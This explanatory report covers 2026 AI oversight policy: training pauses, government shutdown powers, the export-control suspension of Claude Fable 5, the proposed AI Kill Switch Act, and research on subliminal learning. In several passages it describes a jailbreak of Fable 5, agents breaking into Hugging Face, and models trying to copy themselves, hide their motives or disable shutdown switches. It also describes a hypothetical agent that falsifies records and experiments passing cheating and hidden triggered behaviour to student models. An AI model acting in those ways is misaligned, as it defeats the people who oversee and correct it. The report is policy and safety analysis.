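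OpenAI made its proposal on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The essay calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety improved. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

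Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that a model gives to the words that actually come next. If it gives the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, its perplexity over the two is

√(2 × 8) = 4.

A perplexity of four means that, on average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Developers can measure perplexity during training, so they could agree on a value in advance and stop when the model reaches it.

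But perplexity does not measure whether a model stays within its instructions. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, and OpenAI's training pauses mainly concerned reinforcement learning. The company would therefore also use other tests, and it wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Tech Trenches notes that the essay gives no number or date and names no body to enforce the limits.

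### The cost of pausing and competitors' releases

OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and Amodei calls Anthropic's delays "costly". Neither company has published a figure. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in a six-week delay.

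Each week of lost work may also set a developer back further than it used to. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of work forgoes about as much progress as losing twelve weeks would have a year earlier.

Anthropic and OpenAI were also competing, so either could lose customers to the other by waiting. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three days after Anthropic disclosed its summer pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

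Critics interpret the same releases differently. Axios observed in September that neither company was stopping and that both preferred the milder word "pacing". Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic delayed a training run nobody could see while releasing on schedule the products it needed to sell. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) mocks Altman for worrying about the speed of AI when his own company is building it.

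Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, WPXI reported. Part of the rise may have been unrelated to the essay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. Investors may also have thought a safer company was worth more, or that the delay was too short to matter.

The companies reply that they should slow down together. In August Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries", according to Fortune. A shared pause would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping. It would also make outside checks more important, since each company would want to know that the others had stopped.

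## Government power to order a shutdown, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to begin and end their 2026 pauses. Since 2024, lawmakers have tried to take over part of that decision. They first tried to make developers build a way to shut models down, and later sought the power to order a shutdown. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to stop two models three days after their release.

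### California's full-shutdown bill

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off customers who trained or ran models on them.

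The bill left the decision to shut down a model to its developer. Each company would have described in a safety protocol when it would do so, and would have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against a company that broke the law, so a judge might in effect have ordered a shutdown. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked each company's compliance every year.

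Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that programmers would hesitate to build on open models that someone else could switch off. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had by then limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. This answered much of the objection, but it also meant that the bill would not have required anyone to be able to shut down downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

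Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but does not require them to build a way to shut their models down.

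### The European Commission's power

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. SB 1047 did not give a regulator this power. In EU law, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers products that customers already have. The Act defines both terms for complete AI systems, so it is unclear how a company would recall a bare set of weights.

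A case could begin with a warning from a panel of independent scientists who suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission's AI Office can then test the model through an API or with access to its source code. Before demanding anything, the Commission may discuss the problem with the company. If the company offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. If the company ignores a formal demand, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

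The evidence the Commission needs depends on which measure it demands. To require safeguards against a systemic risk, it must have tested the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". For the more drastic step of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU law's general principle of proportionality still applies, and companies can go to the EU's courts.

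The Commission's power covers supply in the EU market but does not extend to stopping a training run. A company that withdrew its model from Europe could continue to serve the rest of the world. It would have to separate European customers from others, which internet addresses and billing details would let it do fairly well. The American order of June 2026 instead separated users by nationality.

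### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

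The order required Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals, whether they were abroad or in the United States. American export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship. So Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order still allowed to use them.

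Advance notice might have allowed a narrower suspension. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, so some permitted users could be separated from the rest once the two sides had time to identify them. A company that had already verified its customers' nationality could have separated them on the first day, but it would have had to collect identity documents from millions of people in case of such an order.

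### The disputed evidence

The government issued the order after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic replied that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work that its filters blocked only as a precaution. It had set the filters to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would be unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

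These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report added little to what attackers could already do, but weaker evidence about what else the same method might have produced. On 12 June, officials knew that researchers had got past the safeguards of a model released three days earlier. Anthropic described the model behind those safeguards as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. An official who did not yet know the limits of the jailbreak had a reason to stop the model before investigating.

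Anthropic says the jailbreak did not expose any of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos. It also says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of the old safeguards, whose reported weakness led to the order, though they may have reached that view only after the suspension began.

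This is Anthropic's version of events, and the company had a commercial interest in showing that its product was safe. In it, Anthropic does not name the official who issued the order or give the standard of evidence the government applied. The statement about CAISI is Anthropic's own summary. The government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5, the less protected version, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. This suggests that officials were mainly worried about who could reach the model, and did not think it too dangerous for anyone to use.

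### What users had in the meantime

The order covered only the two new models, so customers could return to older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 or use a competitor's. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and few businesses could have come to depend on it. An order against a model that companies had used for a year would have caused far more disruption. Anthropic did not say how many users the order affected or which models they used instead.

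The organisations with access to Mythos 5 were using it to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers did. The first to regain access waited two weeks. If no other model could do this work as well, the order delayed some security fixes while reducing the risk of attack.

### The new safeguards and the return of the models

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a better classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. The new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. If it blocks a request to Fable 5, the user receives a notice and the system rolls back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for that request only.

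The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic describes no change to the model's weights, so the main safety improvement during the suspension was a filter around the same model.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the order, and said access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. It was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

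Anthropic also proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it requires and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Governments could use such a scale as a trigger for action, but the companies designing it make the models that governments might then stop.

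Anthropic might have struggled to challenge the order in court. The main American law on commercial exports, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. If the June order relied on that law, Anthropic could still have raised constitutional objections, but it could not have argued that the agency acted on poor evidence, as challengers ordinarily can. The government therefore already had a quick way to stop a model, with few of the protections that Congress discussed the following month.

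### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office presented the bill as a way to slow or stop systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off some or all users, and shut the model down. It covers companies that offer others an AI system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices, and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. It exempts non-commercial and academic uses.

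The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds of incident:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
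- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The second kind is fairly easy to recognise, but it applies only after the harm has happened. The last kind is much broader. The bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights, but the general definition could cover lesser faults. An official could argue that a chatbot that flatters people to win their approval is pursuing an unintended goal. The bill would not allow a full shutdown in that case, because the order must be proportionate to the incident.

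The Secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill does not specify how strong the evidence must be. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

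After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check, for example by inspecting the company's premises. Preserving the weights protects evidence and allows the company to restore the model later. But the requirement would also prevent the company from destroying a model so dangerous that its theft would be a disaster, the case that worried Olle Häggström.

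### Appeals, penalties and the end of an order

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The company could ask the judges to suspend the order during the review, but they might hesitate to overrule a security official who claimed that the model was dangerous.

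The order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it. If a company repaired the fault in the third month, both deadlines for challenging the order would already have passed, and the bill would not require the Secretary to examine the repair or give reasons for refusing to restore the model. By contrast, when the sponsor of a suspended drug trial has answered all the FDA's concerns, the agency must respond within 30 days.

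Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is almost 15 times the daily revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one with $50 billion. A very large company might therefore find it cheaper to pay than to shut down its main product, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to compel it to comply.

The bill does not require anyone to test the switch. The department would have to issue binding rules on shutdown capabilities within 90 days of the law taking effect, but would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown. Unless the binding rules required a rehearsal, a company could discover during an emergency that its switch did not work.

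The government would also depend on the company to notice the incident, and the company would then have 15 days to report it. In that time, a faulty model doing 10 harmful tasks an hour, as in the invented example at the start of this subject, could do 10 × 24 × 15 = 3,600 more.

### Whether the bill covers tests

The bill might not apply to the kind of incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the Hugging Face break-in began during a test. The break-in also used a model that OpenAI had not released.

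The testing exception may matter more than the fact that the model was unreleased. The bill would apply only to companies that sell a covered system, but whether a system is covered depends only on the cost of the computing used to develop it. The Secretary could therefore argue that an unreleased model from a company such as OpenAI is covered. The Secretary could also argue that the agents left the test when they attacked another company, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the developer could reasonably argue that the exception still applies.

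Congress could resolve the dispute by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. A developer could then provoke dangerous behaviour in a secure test environment without risking an emergency order, but an escape from that environment would count as an incident.

### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has instead proposed letting companies decide when to shut down their own models. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to have a kill switch, but not give the government the power to trigger it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected.

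Paul warned that such an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into systems that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.

This table compares the two bills with the powers governments already have. A dash marks a point that Kennedy's description of his bill does not specify.

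| | EU AI Act | June 2026 export controls | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A breach of the Act or a systemic risk | Report of a jailbreak | One of four kinds of incident | A system becomes uncontrollable |
| Who decides | European Commission | US government | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company |
| Standard of proof | "Necessary and appropriate" | Anthropic reports none | The Secretary "determines" that an incident occurred | The company's judgement |
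| Court review | EU courts | Probably very limited | Federal appeals court | No government order to review |
| Duty to test the switch | None | None | None in the bill | – |
| How the stop ends | Commission may accept binding commitments | Government lifted the controls after new safeguards | No rule | The company decides |

Kennedy's bill would make a company's power to stop its model more reliable, but would leave that power with the company. Developers that offer a model through their own servers can already cut off access, and Anthropic did so within a day in June. The requirement would matter most if a company had deployed its model on other firms' machines without keeping a way to stop it.

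Two days after Paul's objection, Governor Newsom issued an executive order intended to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues include the order among recent proposals. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown duty.

Senator Bernie Sanders's Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act would go further than the AI Kill Switch Act by making companies wait for permission instead of letting them continue until an official finds an incident. According to Sanders's office, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had begun work and written clear rules. It would also ban systems that can subvert commands to shut them down.

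### The bills in December 2026

Congress has passed none of these bills. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins and unfinished bills lapse. On 18 November House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post in the chamber, and he will be better placed to promote the bill when he joins the leadership in January.

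The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still need Republican support because most bills require 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. President Trump has resisted measures that could slow the AI industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes some openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

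Congress might also limit what the states can do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would let states keep stricter rules. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

Cooperation with the government before a release remains voluntary. Under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, companies may let the government examine a model's hacking abilities up to 30 days before wider release, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. If officials had tested Fable 5 for a month beforehand, they might have found the jailbreak before anyone depended on the model, but they could also have missed it, since testers can't try every possible prompt.

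### Who can carry out an order

A shutdown order is useful only if its recipient can stop the system. Feldgoise and colleagues describe switches at many levels, from the chips and data centers that run a model to the software and networks it acts through. Which switch to use depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the developer can close the account, or a network company can block the criminal's IP address. If an agent has escaped without its developer's knowledge, several companies may have to act together, and a broader shutdown may be justified even though it disrupts innocent customers.

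Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button can turn off AI, because a strong system runs on many computers. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), written for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines the most drastic method, cutting off electricity. It places a power cutoff last of six steps because it is the least precise and most costly. The last column of the table applies the AI Kill Switch Act to each step.

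| Step | Who acts | How it could fail | What the AI Kill Switch Act would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough | Duty to report known incidents |
| Disconnect the system voluntarily and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts nobody knows about | Order to a covered company |
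| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines | Order to a covered company |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it | Only if the operator is itself a covered company |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies and data centre operators | One connection remains open | No clear power |
| Cut power from the grid | Electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the machines running, or the agent uses computers abroad | No clear power |

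Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's power quickly. If the private companies refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court. Even then, cutting grid power might have little effect at first. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

Officials would also have to find the site where the model is running. Running a finished model takes much less computing than training one, so many smaller and less visible sites could host it. Cutting the power would not work if an agent could copy itself to another site before officials located it and issued an order. Semafor reported in July that models had already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable a switch. These attempts do not show that a model can escape, but they are a reason to test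 a shutdown against a model that resists.

### A case that the bill would miss

The Brown paper considers a moderately dangerous agent in a known location. A mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and electricity companies. It creates new accounts for itself, extracts payments and gives its owner false records.

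The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials little help here. The company that runs the agent may earn less than $500 million from it, in which case the bill would not cover that company. The bill may cover the original developer, but the developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines. An order to the developer could stop its other customers from using the base model while the dangerous copy continued to run. The data centre's owner could switch off the machines, but the bill would not clearly allow the Secretary to order that.

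Congress could extend the emergency power to any company that controls the relevant machines, whatever its revenue. That would cover this case but also give the Secretary power over many more businesses. Colgan and colleagues argue that existing proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

### Arguments for government authority

A company that stops its own model bears the losses, while much of the harm from continuing may fall on other people, so it has a reason to wait for stronger evidence than the public would want. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a related argument in December after questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about a suspected Chinese spy. She said his conduct showed why Congress had to regulate, according to AP.

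Unlike a single company, a government can order several developers to stop at once, so that none gains from another's pause. It may also have intelligence about a planned attack, and it can compel cloud and network companies to cooperate even if they have no contract with the developer. These powers would matter most when the developer is willing to stop but no longer controls every copy of its model.

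The companies' record in 2026 weakens part of this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training without a government order, and OpenAI shelved a model before release. But after its staff had found a problem, OpenAI resumed the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An official would have known less about the system than the staff and might have made the same mistake, but could at least have asked for an explanation before the tests resumed.

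Public opinion gives elected officials some reason to act. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. But Frazier considers it dangerously unclear who should use a kill switch, what it should turn off and when its use is justified.

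### Abuse of the power

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes or to favour a competitor. It could also threaten a shutdown to make a company change how its chatbot answers political questions. The company might comply without a formal order, which would leave a court nothing to review.

The AI Kill Switch Act provides some protection against this by requiring the Secretary to consult two other officials, identify a covered incident and report to Congress. But the consulted officials serve the same president and cannot veto the order. The vague definition of an unintended goal would also make it easier to find a pretext. Congress could require a judge's approval for any order that lasts more than a few days, and a public statement of the evidence with any dangerous details removed.

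Opponents of government power might prefer Kennedy's approach, but companies can also misuse a shutdown power. A developer could cut off a customer that had become a competitor and call it a safety measure. Users can sue if the company breaks their contract, but the case would be harder to win if the contract made an exception for emergencies, as O'Brien and colleagues advise.

### Mistakes and the length of a shutdown

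Officials may also stop a safe model by mistake. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the June order stopped one for almost three weeks. But an order can be reasonable even if the model later proves safe, because officials have to act on what they know at the time.

How much evidence they need depends on the cost of stopping. Let *p* be the chance that a model will cause a disaster, *H* the harm from that disaster and *C* the cost of the shutdown. If the shutdown would certainly prevent the disaster, it is worth ordering when

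*p* × *H* > *C*.

Officials can justify a short shutdown with weak evidence, but they need better evidence to continue it. Suppose the disaster they want to prevent would cost $10 billion and a shutdown costs $50 million a day. A one-day shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. A 19-day shutdown costs $950 million, so the chance must be above 9.5%. These figures are invented, but the required chance rises whenever the cost grows with time and the danger does not.

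This is an argument for an emergency order that expires after a few days unless the government produces more evidence. The company would have to share its test results in that time, and a judge or independent panel could examine them. If the company deliberately withheld the evidence, letting the order expire would be dangerous, so the order should continue until the company cooperates.

### Dependence on the model

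TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown order would leave businesses unable to continue their work. The doctor's prescription software in Paul's example might be too small to fall under the AI Kill Switch Act, but if it relied on a covered model, it would stop when that model did.

The bill partly addresses this problem. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require milder measures, such as slowing the model or disabling one of its abilities. The Secretary would also have to consider moving essential services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. That could let a hospital work slowly for a few hours instead of cancelling surgeries.

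But the Secretary only has to consider these measures. The hospital might have nothing to switch to unless it and the developer had agreed on a fallback in advance, as O'Brien and colleagues advise.

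## What a rollback cannot undo once a model has helped build its successor

An emergency order can shut down a faulty model. But if the model has already helped build a successor, the successor may have the same fault, and the company may not know to look for it.

### Four routes from one model to the next

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that developers use models to write synthetic training text, filter pretraining material, label the better of two answers and judge outputs. A model that favours flattering answers could pass this preference to its successor by scoring such answers highly, even if the successor never trained on text the model wrote.

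A faulty model can also affect its successor through the code it writes. If it makes a mistake in a program that filters training data, harmful text may enter the next training run. If it writes a test that is too easy, the company may release a model it should have held back. The filter and the test both stay in the company's shared code after a rollback.

Models also influence which research a company pursues. Suppose a model misreads an experiment and reports that a safer training method doesn't work. Staff drop the method and train later models without it. Nobody could find this mistake by inspecting the successor's data or code.

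Anyone who has downloaded or stolen the faulty model's weights can use its output to train their own models. The developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A faulty model can pass its fault to a model trained on its output, even after a company deletes everything that shows the fault. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often than before, although it had never received the instruction.

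The effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same base model weights. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues report that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports similar results for two families of open-weight models. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo model named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2% before training. An OLMo model trained on numbers from a cat-loving Qwen model named cats 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% before.

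One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), is that the teacher's instruction has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The student learns a similar addition while learning to imitate the teacher. That addition would probably have a different effect in a model with different weights.

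This kind of transfer is much less likely when a company pretrains the successor from scratch, because the successor then does not share a base with the faulty model. But companies also make several versions from one pretrained model, as the K2 Team did with its five specialist copies. Models that outsiders build from the same open-weight model also share a base.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a teacher model can also pass more dangerous traits to student models through number sequences. They steered a teacher to cheat at chess against a program it could beat only by tampering with the game, then trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control groups whose teachers had not learned to cheat.

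In another experiment, the researchers trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names, so a tester who tried only male names would have missed the behavior.

### How robust the effect is

Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of training that keeps the original weights and adds a small correction. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the result as

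W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

W₀ is a table of original weights, and B and A are two smaller tables that training can change. The rank *r* sets their size, and α scales the correction. In a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full training can change 16 million numbers, but a rank-1 correction changes only 8,000.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights on 10,000 sequences. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same instructions it had in training and in 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

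Feng and colleagues then tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank. After training on about 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, the student model named cats 3% of the time with full training and 87% with a rank-1 correction. Full training could also transfer the preference, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than rank-2 training.

Developers train on far more synthetic text than this. The K2 Team, for example, used trillions of tokens. But the experiments gave extra training to finished models, so they are weak evidence about pretraining.

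Filtering can fail even when the developer knows what to look for. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and an AI judge told about the hidden preference removes any answer that shows it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, in some cases from a teacher with a different base model. Later work found faint traces of the preference in those answers, which people and AI judges could often recognise.

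A model can even pass on a bias by choosing data that it did not write. In logit-linear selection, researchers take an existing collection of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keep the pairs that best fit a biasing instruction. Feng and colleagues give the score as

w = [log π(r⁺|p,s) − log π(r⁻|p,s)] − [log π(r⁺|p) − log π(r⁻|p)].

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, *p* is the question, *s* is the instruction, r⁺ is the preferred answer and r⁻ is the rejected one. Suppose an instruction to love cats makes the preferred answer four times as likely as the rejected one, instead of twice. The score is then log 4 − log 2, or about 0.69. A student model trained on the highest-scoring pairs can pick up the love of cats. The researchers selected for this bias deliberately, and a faulty model that graded data for another purpose would probably transfer a bias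 less efficiently.

### How much of the work Claude does

The best available evidence on code and research choices measures how much of the work models do, but not how many faults they pass on. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code rather than their quality.

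Researchers also do much besides coding. In a July note, METR (2026) derived their overall productivity gain from the growth in code. In one version of its model, if coding is a share β of the work, eight times as much code makes a researcher 8^β times as productive. With an assumed share of one quarter, that is about 1.7 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The November estimate rests on 11 weeks of research, in which METR examined test scores and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

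METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that means it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

These figures are uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers must rely heavily on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),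 he argued that full publication could show others how to go faster.

The finding may also affect Anthropic's obligations, because its safety policy counts a model as "highly capable" if AI has doubled the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

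### What a rollback across generations would need

To undo a faulty model's influence, a company would have to find everything the model contributed and every later model that used any of it, then repeat the search for each of those models. This requires provenance records, which show where each piece of data, code or advice came from and where the company used it.

| The faulty model's contribution | Record needed | How to remove its influence |
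|---|---|---|
| Training text or scores | Which model produced each item, and which training runs used it | Return to a checkpoint from before its first use and retrain |
| Code | Which model wrote each change | Review or rewrite it |
| Tests | Which model wrote each test, and which releases depended on it | Write new tests and repeat the release checks |
| Research choices | What evidence staff relied on | Repeat the experiments |
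| Weights outside the company | Who has copies, which is usually unknown | No reliable method |

According to Mowshowitz's account, the Anthropic data that METR saw included counts of code and merge requests, spending on AI agents, and documents about autonomous research. Totals like these measure how much the models do. To trace a fault, staff would also need to record which version of the model produced each item, and store that record where no model could alter it.

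The company also needs an earlier version it has good reason to trust. Keeping old checkpoints, as Anthropic has promised to do for released models, meets only part of this need. Staff would also have to check the old version for the newly discovered fault, using tests that no suspect model had written.

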